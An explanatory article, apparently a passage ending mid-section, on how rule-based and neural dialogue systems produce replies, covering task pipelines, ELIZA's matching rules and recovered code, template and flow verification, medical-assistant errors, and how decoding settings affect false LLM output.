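# Neural and rule-based dialogue systems: control and incorrect output in task-based and open-domain conversation

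## What dialogue systems do and what control over them means

A dialogue system is a computer program that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Airlines and banks use them to handle customers' requests, phones include them as voice assistants, and many people chat with them for company or out of curiosity. Programmers have built them since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA was a *rule-based* system, in which every reply comes from patterns and sentences that people have written. In a *neural* system, a network trained on large amounts of text composes the reply word by word. Neural systems can handle a far wider range of conversation, but they can also produce statements that are false or that their operator has forbidden.

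Neural and rule-based systems can both be used for task-based or open-domain conversation. A *task-based* system (also called "task-oriented") helps a user complete a defined job, such as booking a table. An *open-domain* system converses on any subject and has no fixed job.

### From a request to a reply

Suppose a passenger types to an airline, "I'm on the Friday flight to Denver, could I go Saturday morning instead?" The classic way to handle such a message is a pipeline of four components. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2021), presents this pipeline as a more elaborate descendant of GUS, a 1977 program for planning air trips. Voice systems add speech recognition at the front and speech synthesis at the end.

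The language understanding component runs first. It extracts the subject of the message (air travel), the passenger's intent (to change a booking) and the details, which fill *slots*, the named pieces of information that the task needs: the destination is Denver, the old date Friday, the new date Saturday and the new time morning. Programmers can do this with handwritten patterns. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of an alarm clock whose pattern covers "wake me", "set an alarm" and "get me up", and research systems have used hand-built grammars with thousands of rules. A crude pattern would fail on the flight request, which mentions two days, if it took the first as the new date and rebooked the passenger for the day she already has. Programmers can instead train a neural network on sentences that people have labelled. The network tags each word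 as the beginning of a particular slot's value, the inside of one, or neither, so *n* slots require 2*n* + 1 tags. In "San Francisco", for example, "San" begins a destination and "Francisco" continues it.

The *dialogue state tracker* records the current value of each slot. If the passenger adds "actually, afternoon is better", that message contains no city or date, so the tracker has to change one slot and keep the others. A few lines of code that overwrite a slot whenever a new value appears are often enough. A learned tracker may instead use a classifier for each slot to estimate whether the latest message changes its value. Corrections are harder to handle. Jurafsky and Martin report that in TOOT, an early spoken system, the speech recogniser made word errors in users' corrections at twice the usual rate, partly because annoyed people exaggerate their pronunciation.

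The *dialogue policy* then selects what the system does next, such as requesting a missing detail, looking up flights, confirming or refusing. It is distinct from the airline's *business rules*, such as a ban on changes to its cheapest fares, though designers often enforce those rules at this point. GUS had about the simplest policy possible. It asked questions until the slots were full, queried the database and reported the result. A more careful hand-written policy compares the speech recogniser's confidence score with three thresholds, α, β and γ. Below α, the system rejects the utterance and asks the user to repeat it. Between α and β, it asks for explicit confirmation ("You want to leave on Saturday, is that correct?"). Between β and γ, it includes the confirmation in the next question ("What time on Saturday?"), and above γ it proceeds without confirming. Designers may also require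 explicit confirmation wherever a mistake would be serious, such as before the system transfers money.

A learned policy puts estimated probabilities in place of such thresholds. At turn *i* it selects the action

$$\hat{A}_i = \arg\max_{A} P(A \mid \text{Frame}_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, U_{i-1}),$$

that is, the most probable action given the slots and their values so far, the system's last action and the user's last message. Designers can also train a policy by reward. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues did this in 2017 for a film-recommendation system with only three actions: run the query, confirm, or request missing information. A dialogue that ended with the right slot values earned a large reward and one with wrong values a large penalty. Each question cost a little as well, since otherwise the system might go on confirming everything.

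The policy outputs a *meaning representation*, which *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (Vázquez and Torres, 2026) describes as the set of slots and values that the reply should express, usually with a label for the reply's purpose. For the passenger it might be `offer(flight=212, day=Saturday, departs=09:15)`. The generation component turns this into words. With a *template*, a sentence that a designer writes in advance with gaps for the values, the output is always "Flight 212 leaves on Saturday at 09:15, shall I book it?" A network trained on pairs of meaning representations and sentences can word the offer in many ways. A method between these two trains the network to write sentences with placeholders for the names and times, which ordinary code then replaces with the values. This makes a wrong departure time much less likely, though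 the network can still leave out the placeholder for it.

### Rules, networks and the range between them

A designer can make these choices separately for each component, so "rule-based" and "neural" are the ends of a range. In 2021, most commercial systems were in between. A company might write rules for interpreting messages, run them on incoming ones, and train a classifier on the resulting labels. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the classifier often outperforms the rules, although the rules may remain more precise on hard cases such as negation ("not Saturday").

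Another advantage of the pipeline is that a team can replace one component and leave the rest alone, because each component does one job and depends little on the internals of the others. *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025), a survey, calls these properties high cohesion and low coupling. The pipeline also gives the airline an obvious place for its ban on changing cheap fares: a condition attached to the "change a booking" intent. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) lists the ability to plug in business rules for each intent among the attractions of early customer-service pipelines.

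Fully neural systems have no separate components. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, call a system *end-to-end* when it learns to map conversation to reply without an intermediate representation of meaning, such as an intent. When such a system goes wrong, developers have no table of slots to inspect. There are good reasons to accept this limitation. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* recounts that end-to-end models matched or beat pipelines on some benchmarks as the datasets grew, and *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) notes that the newest ones need far less labelled data for each task than earlier networks did.

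Those newest systems are *large language models* (LLMs). An LLM is a large neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-part (a *token*). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Introduction*, explain that developers train the network first on enormous quantities of text and then on instructions paired with responses, and that the model can still give factually wrong answers afterwards. An operator such as the airline usually steers an LLM through the *system prompt*, written instructions that software places ahead of the user's first message. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens.

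A developer can write the ban on changing cheap fares into the dialogue policy as code, which keeps the program from reaching the step that alters the booking. If the ban is instead a sentence in the system prompt, it is part of the text on which the network's probabilities depend, so a forbidden offer becomes less likely but is still possible. This matters more when the LLM is an *agent*, able to call other programs such as the booking database, because it then produces commands by the same token prediction that produces its replies.

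A pipeline also chooses explicitly between asking the user a question and acting, while an LLM does not make that choice explicitly. In August 2026 Jurafsky and Martin still described language models as poor at establishing mutual understanding with users. They cite 2024 work by Shaikh and colleagues in which models avoided clarification questions and so proceeded on wrong assumptions, though newer models may do better.

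Dialogue systems have moved quickly towards the neural end. In 2021, Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* could still place the GUS architecture beneath most, if not all, commercial digital assistants. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) now keep frame-based dialogue as a web-only appendix and give the whole first volume to LLMs (their chapter on agents is still unwritten). Practice is more mixed than this suggests. Vázquez and Torres observe that task-based systems commonly stay modular because people find a pipeline easier to understand and control. *DuIVRS-2* (2026), which presents an LLM-based telephone system for collecting details about places, describes the same shift away from modular designs, but reports that production limits, stability and response time typically constrain existing methods in deployment.

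### Where a correct answer comes from

Judging a reply wrong requires something to compare it with, and a task provides this in the passenger's goal and the airline's database. If her fare allows changes, the booking should show the Saturday flight by the end of the conversation. Smaller errors along the way can also be counted. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user requests an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104. If the system records 11:30, one of the three slots is wrong.

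*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a test of LLM agents built on this principle. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent under test has database tools and a set of guidelines. The test compares the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. This comparison depends on a correct answer key, but *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a benchmark page at Princeton, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys and contradictory guidelines.

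In open-domain conversation there is usually no key at all. Someone who writes "How are you?" leaves no booking to check afterwards, and thousands of replies would do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of the Evolution of Language Model-Based Dialogue Systems*, set out the contrast formally. Write *c* for the conversation so far, *K* for an outside source of knowledge and *r* for the reply. A task-based system first derives from *c* a summary *b* of what the user wants, which is the tracked state again. It uses *b* to query the database *K*, gets a result *s*, and generates the reply from all of these:

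$$P(r \mid c, K) = f(r \mid c, b, s)\, f(b \mid c).$$

So a system can keep part of the pipeline's structure even when one network performs every step. An open-domain system may also search a source, using the conversation as the query. In small talk, however, there is no *K*, and the reply depends only on *c*, which often doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the reply is true.

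When a user demanded a song on the spot, BlenderBot, a neural chatbot that Facebook released a few years ago, replied that it needed a few days because it was a teacher without much free time. The reply is passable as small talk, even funny, but it is false, and the program had no record of its own life to consult. Developers have often scored such chatbots on how humanlike or engaging they are, and Dinan and colleagues point out that these evaluations do not directly account for real-world effects such as safety.

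Task-based and open-domain conversation overlap. Wang and colleagues class factual question answering as open-domain, even though a question such as who won the 2022 World Cup has exactly one right answer. They also find that the boundary is increasingly blurred because a single LLM now serves both. The passenger can ask about her fare and then, in the same chat window, ask what to see in Denver.

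### Fluent, correct, controlled

It is easy to run together three properties of a reply. *Fluency* is whether it reads as natural language that fits the conversation. *Correctness* is whether it agrees with the facts, the database and the business rules. *Controllability* belongs to the system behind the reply: it is how reliably a designer can make that system produce, or avoid, a specified kind of output. Suppose that the passenger holds one of the cheap fares that nobody may change, and that this invented reply appears on her screen:

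> Good news! I've moved you to the 9.40 to Denver on Saturday, and because you gave us more than 24 hours' notice there's no change fee.

The sentence is in correct English, but the booking is still for Friday, no flight leaves at 9.40, and the airline has no rule about notice. The designer did not determine any of this content either. No one wrote the sentence or a rule that produces it, the system prompt may well contain an instruction against it, and the same request tomorrow might get a correct refusal.

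Other combinations are possible. A template that takes the change fee from an outdated table produces fluent, fully controlled output that is wrong every time. In a restaurant example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the pattern "serves [cuisine] food" produces "serves seafood food" for a fish restaurant. This output is accurate and entirely predictable, but no native speaker would say it.

Controlling what a system says also does not control how a user interprets it. Dinan and colleagues reproduce a case from a 2018 study by Bickmore and colleagues, in which a participant told Apple's Siri about taking OxyContin for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri replied that it had set a "chronic back pain" alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking until ten was fine. The reply looks very much like a filled template, and the potential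 harm was assessed as death.

Wording and content need separate measurements. Vázquez and Torres trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, to turn meaning representations into sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference sentence, and separately with Slot Accuracy, which measures how many of the input values appear in the output. Word overlap was a weaker guide to quality than measures of meaning, but some of the meaning measures also often missed omissions. This is unsurprising because a sentence that lacks only the departure time looks almost the same as one that includes it.

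Handwritten rules offer high precision, and in a narrow domain experts can write enough of them to cover most of what users will ask. But the work is slow and expensive, and users keep making requests that no pattern matches. Replacing written rules with learned generation therefore affects both coverage and control, and the gains and losses may differ between changing a flight and casual conversation. In 2021 Dinan and colleagues judged response generation for open-domain systems "hard to control", with only first steps taken towards a remedy. They were writing about chatbots trained on sources such as Reddit and Twitter conversations. LLMs that follow written instructions have since come into general use, and operators can steer them in a way they could not steer those chatbots, although the instructions only change how likely different outputs are.

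## How a rule-based system chooses its words

ELIZA is small enough that a reader can trace each step from a user's message to the reply. Weizenbaum (1966) published the algorithm and the whole script for DOCTOR, the psychotherapist persona. He modelled DOCTOR on the school of Carl Rogers, whose therapists often turn a patient's statements back into questions.

ELIZA's program only matches and rearranges text. The keywords and their rules are in the script, a separate data file. Loading a different script could change ELIZA's subject or even its language, and scripts in Welsh and German already existed in 1966.

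### One sentence through ELIZA

Weizenbaum uses the input "You are very helpful" as an example. ELIZA reads it from left to right and looks up each word in the script's dictionary of keywords. When it reaches a comma or full stop, it deletes everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it has not, so it only ever works on one phrase. ELIZA cuts "Well" from "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", but keeps all of "You are very helpful" because it has no comma or full stop in the middle.

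ELIZA swaps pronouns during the same pass. The script's entry for "you" begins `YOU = I`, so the text becomes "I are very helpful". Other entries turn "my" into "your", "me" into "you" and "am" into "are". These swaps don't correct the grammar, so the later patterns have to match ungrammatical text.

The script's author can also give a keyword a *rank*, a number that is 0 by default. If a keyword outranks all those before it, ELIZA puts it at the top of a list called the *keystack*. Any other keyword goes to the bottom. Weizenbaum explains the need for ranks with the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me". Without ranks, the first keyword, "I", would decide the reply, perhaps "You say you know everybody laughed at you". A higher rank for "everybody" leads to the better question "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum counts "you" as the only keyword in "You are very helpful",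 although the script in his appendix also has an entry for "are". Both have rank 0, so "are" goes to the bottom and doesn't affect the reply.

ELIZA now takes the top keyword and tries its *decomposition* patterns in order. In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and any other number *n* stands for exactly *n* words. The first pattern for "you", `(0 I REMIND YOU OF 0)`, does not match. The next, `(0 I ARE 0)`, matches and cuts the sentence into four numbered parts: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful".

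Each decomposition pattern has its own *reassembly* rules, which are templates for the reply. The first one here is `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4)`, where 4 means the fourth part, so ELIZA prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL". ELIZA also records that it has used this rule, so the next sentence that matches the same pattern gets a reply beginning "Does it please you to believe". After the fourth template, ELIZA returns to the first.

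Some rules send the input to another keyword's rules instead of producing a reply. An equals sign redirects one keyword to another's rules, so "how" and "when" can share the replies for "what". The rule `NEWKEY` abandons the current keyword and takes the next from the keystack. `PRE` rewrites the text before another keyword's rules apply. For example, after the pronoun swap turns "you're" into "I'm", `PRE` changes it to "I are" and sends it through the patterns for "you".

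If a message contains no keyword, ELIZA replies either with a remark that the script's author listed under the reserved word `NONE` or with the oldest sentence in its memory queue. The DOCTOR script has four such remarks, including "Please go on". Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a message, ELIZA also transforms a copy of the sentence with one of four special templates and adds the result to the queue. In the published conversation, the user mentions early on that their boyfriend made them come. Twelve messages later the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. ELIZA produced this question because "bullies" matched no keyword and an internal counter happened to be in the right state, not because it inferred a connection.

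### What the recovered code corrected

For decades people knew ELIZA mainly through copies. Bernie Cosell's Lisp version spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a short BASIC version reached home computers through a magazine in 1977. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jeff Shrager, who wrote the BASIC version, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT in 2021. The printout showed that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in MAD-SLIP, his own list-processing extension to the language MAD, and not in Lisp, as was commonly believed.

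The team got this code running on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024. It lacks the `PRE`, `NEWKEY` and keystack features described in the paper. With the 1966 script, corrected for misprints, it still reproduced the published conversation except in two places. The team had to type "I am depressed" instead of "I'm depressed" because "I'm" needs the missing `PRE` rule. Where the published reply is "What resemblance do you see", this code printed `= DIT`, the script's internal link to another set of rules. The code also crashes on "you are 999 today" because it treats the number as a memory address. Typing a plus sign opens a working "teaching" mode, in which a user can add and re-rank rules during a conversation. Weizenbaum's paper mentioned this ability only briefly.

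Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA picks its memory template at random. According to Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, the recovered code instead computes the choice from the last word of the user's message, so a faithful copy can repeat a conversation exactly, memories included. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), in a post about their book *Inventing ELIZA*, report that the program also treats "but" as a break between phrases. This explains an odd reply in the published conversation. When the user remarks that ELIZA is not very aggressive "but I think you don't want me to notice that", the reply picks up only "not very aggressive". Under the rules in Weizenbaum's paper, it should have included the rest of the sentence too.

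The paper's conversations may have been edited. *Conversations about conversational code*, Digital Humanities Now's summary of work by Mark Marino and colleagues, lists edited conversations among the discrepancies they found. The most famous conversation can't have been edited heavily, because a rerun reproduced it almost exactly.

DOCTOR was only one of the scripts written for ELIZA. Berry and colleagues have found others, including one for mathematics tutoring and one for psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital, and they count at least five major versions of the program. The code of the later versions, which could run several scripts at once, is still missing. Shrager argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and that ELIZA became known as a chatbot by accident, because of how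 copies of it spread.

### From keywords to frames and flows

Later designers kept the pairing of pattern and template but changed other parts of the system. Richard Wallace began A.L.I.C.E., an open-domain chatbot, in 1995 and wrote its rules in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language). Each rule, called a *category*, consists of a pattern and a template. The pattern `WHAT IS *` matches any message that starts with "what is" followed by at least one more word, and the template can reuse whatever the star matched.

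AIML has no author-assigned ranks, but at each word the software usually prefers an exact match to a wildcard (`*`), so it tends to choose the more specific pattern. A template can also send a rewritten message back through the matcher. For example, a category for `COULD YOU TELL ME WHAT * IS` can pass its question to the category for `WHAT IS *`, so one answer covers both phrasings. Authors can limit a category to messages that follow a particular reply, which lets the system respond to "yes" differently after different questions.

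Unlike ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E., the 1977 air-travel program GUS has a task to complete. It keeps its slots in a *frame*, which Jurafsky and Martin define as a knowledge structure that represents the details of the user's task. The designer writes a question for each slot, and the program skips the question if the user has already filled the slot. For example, if a passenger answers the question about her destination with "Denver, on Friday morning", the program can skip the questions about day and time. Designers can also attach rules to slots, such as one that copies a flight's destination into the city slot of a hotel booking.

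A telephone menu is always in one of a fixed number of *states*. Each state has a recorded prompt and a list of keys the caller may press, and each key leads to one next state. Engineers call this a *finite-state* design. It is common in health care, where telephone systems have counselled patients on smoking, diet and taking their medication. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) note in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* that most of the text and speech systems in an earlier review worked in a similar way and offered a choice of things to say at every turn.

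In many commercial *flows*, a designer draws the states and the conditions for moving between them, adds slots for the details, and writes a template for each message the system may need to send. The flow can be entirely rule-based even when a trained classifier interprets the user's free text.

### What a designer can check in advance

In all these systems the reply depends only on the message and on what the program has stored. Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn *t* and $s_t$ the state of the program. Then

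$$(r_t, s_{t+1}) = F(u_t, s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reply and *F* stands for the program and its rules. The same message in the same state gives the same reply every time, which lets a developer replay a faulty conversation and find the rule responsible.

"State" has to include everything the program consults. ELIZA's state includes a record of the templates it has used, so a second "You are very helpful" gets a different answer. If a flow reads a database or a clock, the state includes those too. AIML also lets an author request a random choice among several templates. Repeating an output exactly then requires the same random numbers, but the author still wrote every candidate.

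With templates a designer can go further and list the possible outputs. Take the sentence "There is a [price] [cuisine] restaurant in the [area]", with 3 price ranges, 10 cuisines and 4 areas. If $V_i$ is the set of permitted values for slot *i*, the number of sentences is

$$N = \prod_i |V_i| = 3 \times 10 \times 4 = 120.$$

A person can read all 120 sentences in ten minutes, at five seconds each. They would soon notice that 40 of them contain "a expensive", because one of the price ranges is "expensive". The designer can then correct the template, and no user will see the mistake after that.

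This guarantee covers only the wording, since a filled template is only as accurate as its data. The list can also become too long to read in full. If the designer adds a slot for the restaurant's name and the directory has 2,000 names, there are 240,000 combinations, many of them false. The designer would then check the names and the template separately and read a sample of the results.

If a slot accepts the user's own words, there is no complete list of the system's possible outputs. Someone who types "You are a qualified surgeon" to ELIZA gets "What makes you think I am a qualified surgeon", a sentence that Weizenbaum never saw. He controlled the words around the slot, and the user supplied the rest. The common claim that a rule-based system produces only output its author allowed is strictly true only when the author has also fixed the values that can fill the slots.

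A dialogue flow is a graph of states joined by permitted moves, so designers can check it without reading every conversation. For a telephone system, a short program can start at the greeting, follow every permitted move and mark each state it reaches. Callers can never reach an unmarked state, and they get stuck in any marked state that has no exit, unless it is the end of the call. The same search can test whether a bank's system ever makes a payment before the caller has entered a correct PIN. The designer deletes the move "PIN accepted" and runs the search again. If the program still reaches the payment state, some route avoids the PIN check.

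The search works even if callers can go round in circles for ever, because the number of states is finite. It is also much more thorough than trial calls. A menu with five options at each of six levels has 5⁶ = 15,625 routes from top to bottom, which is too many for testers to dial, but a computer can cover them almost instantly. The main difficulty is that each yes-or-no fact a flow has to remember can double the number of states, so ten such facts can turn one state into 1,024. A computer can still search these if someone has stated the forbidden sequence precisely, but a person would struggle to judge whether each state is sensible.

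Bickmore and colleagues argue for multiple-choice input in medical counselling on these grounds. Designers can validate such a system for every scenario, and patients can see from the options what it can safely handle. With free-text input, designers can't know in advance what patients will type, and patients have to guess what the system can handle.

### Where rules fail

A rule-based system fails most visibly when a message matches none of its patterns. DOCTOR can hide this failure by replying "Please go on", which a therapist could reasonably say in response to almost anything. An airline's system has no such phrase, so it has to ask the passenger to rephrase or transfer her to a member of staff, even though she may well have made an ordinary request in words that nobody anticipated.

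A wrong match is harder to notice because the program continues normally. The published DOCTOR script can produce several. "Same" is a keyword, so in "All the same, I miss my father" ELIZA deletes everything after the comma and replies "In what way". "Computer" has rank 50, far above any family word, so "My brother took the computer when he left me" gets the reply "Do computers worry you". The pronoun swap turns "I need you" into "you need I", which leads to the reply "What would it mean to you if you got I". Each of these rules is sensible for the sentences Weizenbaum had in mind.

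Rules also interfere with one another. Lane and colleagues print a session demonstrating the teaching mode, in which the user adds a greeting for "hi", changes its template to "goodbye" plus the rest of the message, and tries "hi to all my friends". ELIZA replies "YOUR FRIENDS", because "my" has rank 2 and the new keyword has none. The user raises "hi" to rank 9, and the new rule works. But that ranking now applies to every message containing "hi". "Hi my mother is ill" would produce "GOODBYE YOUR MOTHER IS ILL", where the old ranking would have made ELIZA ask about the family.

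One new rule can thus change replies that its author was not thinking about. The largest ELIZA dictionary that Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 contained about 50 keywords, which makes 1,225 pairs that might compete. With 40,000 patterns, a size better suited to a broad open-domain chatbot, there are about 800 million pairs. Most never match the same message, but nobody can read through them all to find those that do. Redirection can also make the program loop without ever replying, if one category passes its message to a second and the second passes it back. Because the system is deterministic, a developer can trace any single failure after it happens, but in a large enough rule set the author may be no better than anyone else at predicting failures.

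Finally, writing patterns to cover the many ways users phrase a request takes a great deal of work. Suppose that passengers open a request to change a flight in six ways, use eight verbs for "change" and refer to the flight in five ways. That makes 240 phrasings before any spelling mistakes. Wildcards reduce the work, but they also let in sentences with the opposite meaning. For example, `* CHANGE * FLIGHT *` matches "please don't change my flight to Denver". Loosening the patterns to reduce unmatched messages usually produces more wrong matches. Weizenbaum recommended starting with a modest script and extending it with experience. He also thought the work was useful because writing a script clearly shows the limits of its author's understanding of the subject.

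### Approved sentences that do harm

A sentence that reviewers would approve can still be dangerous in the wrong context. Bickmore and colleagues give an example from Woebot, a counselling program for depression that mostly offered users fixed choices but at one point invited them to type their negative thoughts freely. If a user entered an intention to commit suicide, Woebot would answer "All of these thoughts are great to work on" and ask which one to start with. The reply suited the thoughts its author expected, but the rule produced it regardless of what the user typed.

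The alarm that Siri set for a participant who had asked about alcohol and OxyContin seems to be a similar case. Siri replied, "I've set your chronic back pain one alarm for 10:00 P.M.," though the participant had mentioned neither an alarm nor ten o'clock. The exchange comes from a laboratory study that the same researchers ran in the winter of 2017–18. They gave 54 people written medical scenarios and had them consult Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words. An internist and a pharmacist then rated the worst harm that could follow from what each participant decided to do.

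The study recorded Siri's replies but did not examine how Siri composed them, so the template is inferred from the wording. The inference is plausible. Jurafsky and Martin's *Conversational Agents* classes Siri with goal-based systems such as those for booking flights, and the odd phrase "chronic back pain one" reads like part of the participant's speech placed in a slot for the alarm's name. If so, language understanding chose the wrong task and generation then worked as designed. Any reviewer would rightly have approved the template "I've set your [name] alarm for [time]".

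The study's totals are less informative about templates, because Siri often displayed web pages and many errors began with the participant. Participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. The action could have caused harm in 49 of these, including 27 in which it could have caused death. The researchers analysed the causes of 44 harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone in 13, the user alone in 20 and both in 11. They had also deliberately written scenarios beyond the assistants' abilities. The products they tested predate the spread of LLMs into voice assistants, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

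With Alexa, 92% of tasks ended without any decision, and only 2 of 136 led to potential harm. With Siri, participants reached a decision far more often, but 27 of 129 tasks led to potential harm. Users disliked Alexa and trusted Siri. An assistant that mostly fails to answer is safer in a test like this but much less useful. Designers face the same trade-off when deciding how strictly a rule should match.

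### The ELIZA effect

The participant who took Siri's alarm for a drinking limit had supplied the missing reasoning. Weizenbaum had described this habit half a century earlier. If someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist doesn't know what a boat is. ELIZA's users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves. People now call this the *ELIZA effect*. Weizenbaum chose a therapist for his script because of this habit, since few other roles let a speaker pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

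Weizenbaum found some users very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that some wanted to be alone while they confided in it. These are anecdotes, not measurements, and he had invited the illusion by telling people to talk as they would to a psychiatrist. His conclusion in 1966 went well beyond therapy. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgement that deserved belief. He saw "a certain danger" in this because people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output.

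Weizenbaum thought a good test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. ELIZA discarded nearly everything it was told, and its script was designed largely to hide this. He proposed that a program meant to be useful would instead have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the user could correct them. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added that the level of understanding a conversation requires depends on its purpose. "Please go on" may be enough for someone who wants to talk about their father, but a person who asks how much they can drink on OxyContin needs a system that can at least report that it has not understood the question.

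## How a neural model chooses its words

Weizenbaum wrote every template that ELIZA could use. A neural model has no such list of approved sentences. At each step its network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often around 100,000 of them. Let *x* be everything in the model's input, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and let *y* be a reply consisting of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

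$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the reply before position *t*. Nothing in this formula refers to the facts. A true reply is likely only if training has made its tokens likely after this particular input.

### A false reply, token by token

Suppose that the passenger with the unchangeable cheap fare asks whether she can move her flight, and the model has so far produced "Changes to this booking are". The network gives each token *i* in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

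$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*T* is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator can often choose. Here is an invented case with a vocabulary of only four tokens:

| Next token | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.4% |
| not | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| subject | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.5% |
| purple | −6 | about 0% | 0.008% | 0.6% |

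The correct continuation is "not permitted", but "free" has the highest score. In this example, the training text contains many airline pages that advertise free changes and few that describe fares like hers. Those pages may all be accurate about the tickets they describe, but their wording is false in a reply about her ticket.

If "free" has a probability of 66.5%, "of" 60% after "free", and "charge" 99% after "free of", the phrase "free of charge" has a probability of 0.665 × 0.6 × 0.99, or about 40%. The later tokens complete a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

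*Decoding* is the procedure for picking tokens. In *sampling*, the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so a passenger who repeats a question may get a different answer. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

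Lowering the temperature makes the words the network already ranks highest more likely, whether or not they are correct. Operators often do this when they want factual answers, but in the table, going from 1 to 0.5 makes the false answer more common. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the correct answer more likely, but it also raises the chance of "purple" from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 180.

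*Truncation* removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-*k* truncation keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* truncation keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the software keeps "free" and "not", which total 91%, and rescales them to 73% and 27%. This makes "purple" impossible but also makes "free" more likely.

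*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so this passenger gets the same wrong answer every time, although rounding differences on a busy server can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Getting the same answer every time is not evidence that it is correct. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used greedy decoding with 12 versions of small open models and did not allow them to decline any question. Depending on the version, only 35% to 61% of the answers to short factual questions were correct.

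### Too many replies to read

The restaurant template with three slots could produce 120 sentences, few enough for a designer to read. Softmax gives every token some probability, because $e^z$ is positive for any score. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each of 20 positions, the number of possible replies is

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

A computer checking a billion replies a second would need 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

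Almost all of these replies are gibberish that no user will ever see, so the figure exaggerates the practical problem. If truncation leaves ten tokens at each position, 10²⁰ replies remain, and the same computer could check them in about 3,000 years. If it leaves two, about a million replies remain. A person who spent five seconds on each would need two months of nonstop work to check the replies to one message in one conversation.

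*Grammar-constrained decoding* is stricter. Before each choice, the software sets the probability of every token that would break a formal grammar to zero. Operators use this when another program has to read the output. For example, a booking system might expect the field `change_allowed` followed by `true` or `false`. The output always follows the grammar, and in this case the designer can list both possible outputs. But both values satisfy the grammar, so the network can still choose the wrong one. A grammar that allows only flight numbers from the latest database search would rule out invented flights, but the model could still offer the passenger a flight on the wrong day.

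Where designers cannot list the replies, they can run many conversations and look at the results. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple for measuring control over generative models, prove how many runs are enough. Suppose that a designer sorts the outcomes into *N* classes and wants to see, with confidence 1 − δ, every class that has a probability of at least *p*. The required number of runs is

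$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

For two classes, "permitted offer" and "forbidden offer", with δ = 0.05 and *p* = 0.001, this comes to 3,688 conversations. If none of them contains a forbidden offer, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. An airline with 100,000 such conversations a month could still make nearly 100 forbidden offers. The guarantee also applies only to the mix of user messages in the test, and real passengers may write quite different ones.

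### Why training produces false statements

In the example, misleading wording was common in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. They call a plausible falsehood a *hallucination*. Others use the term more broadly for any generated content that the input or the facts do not support.

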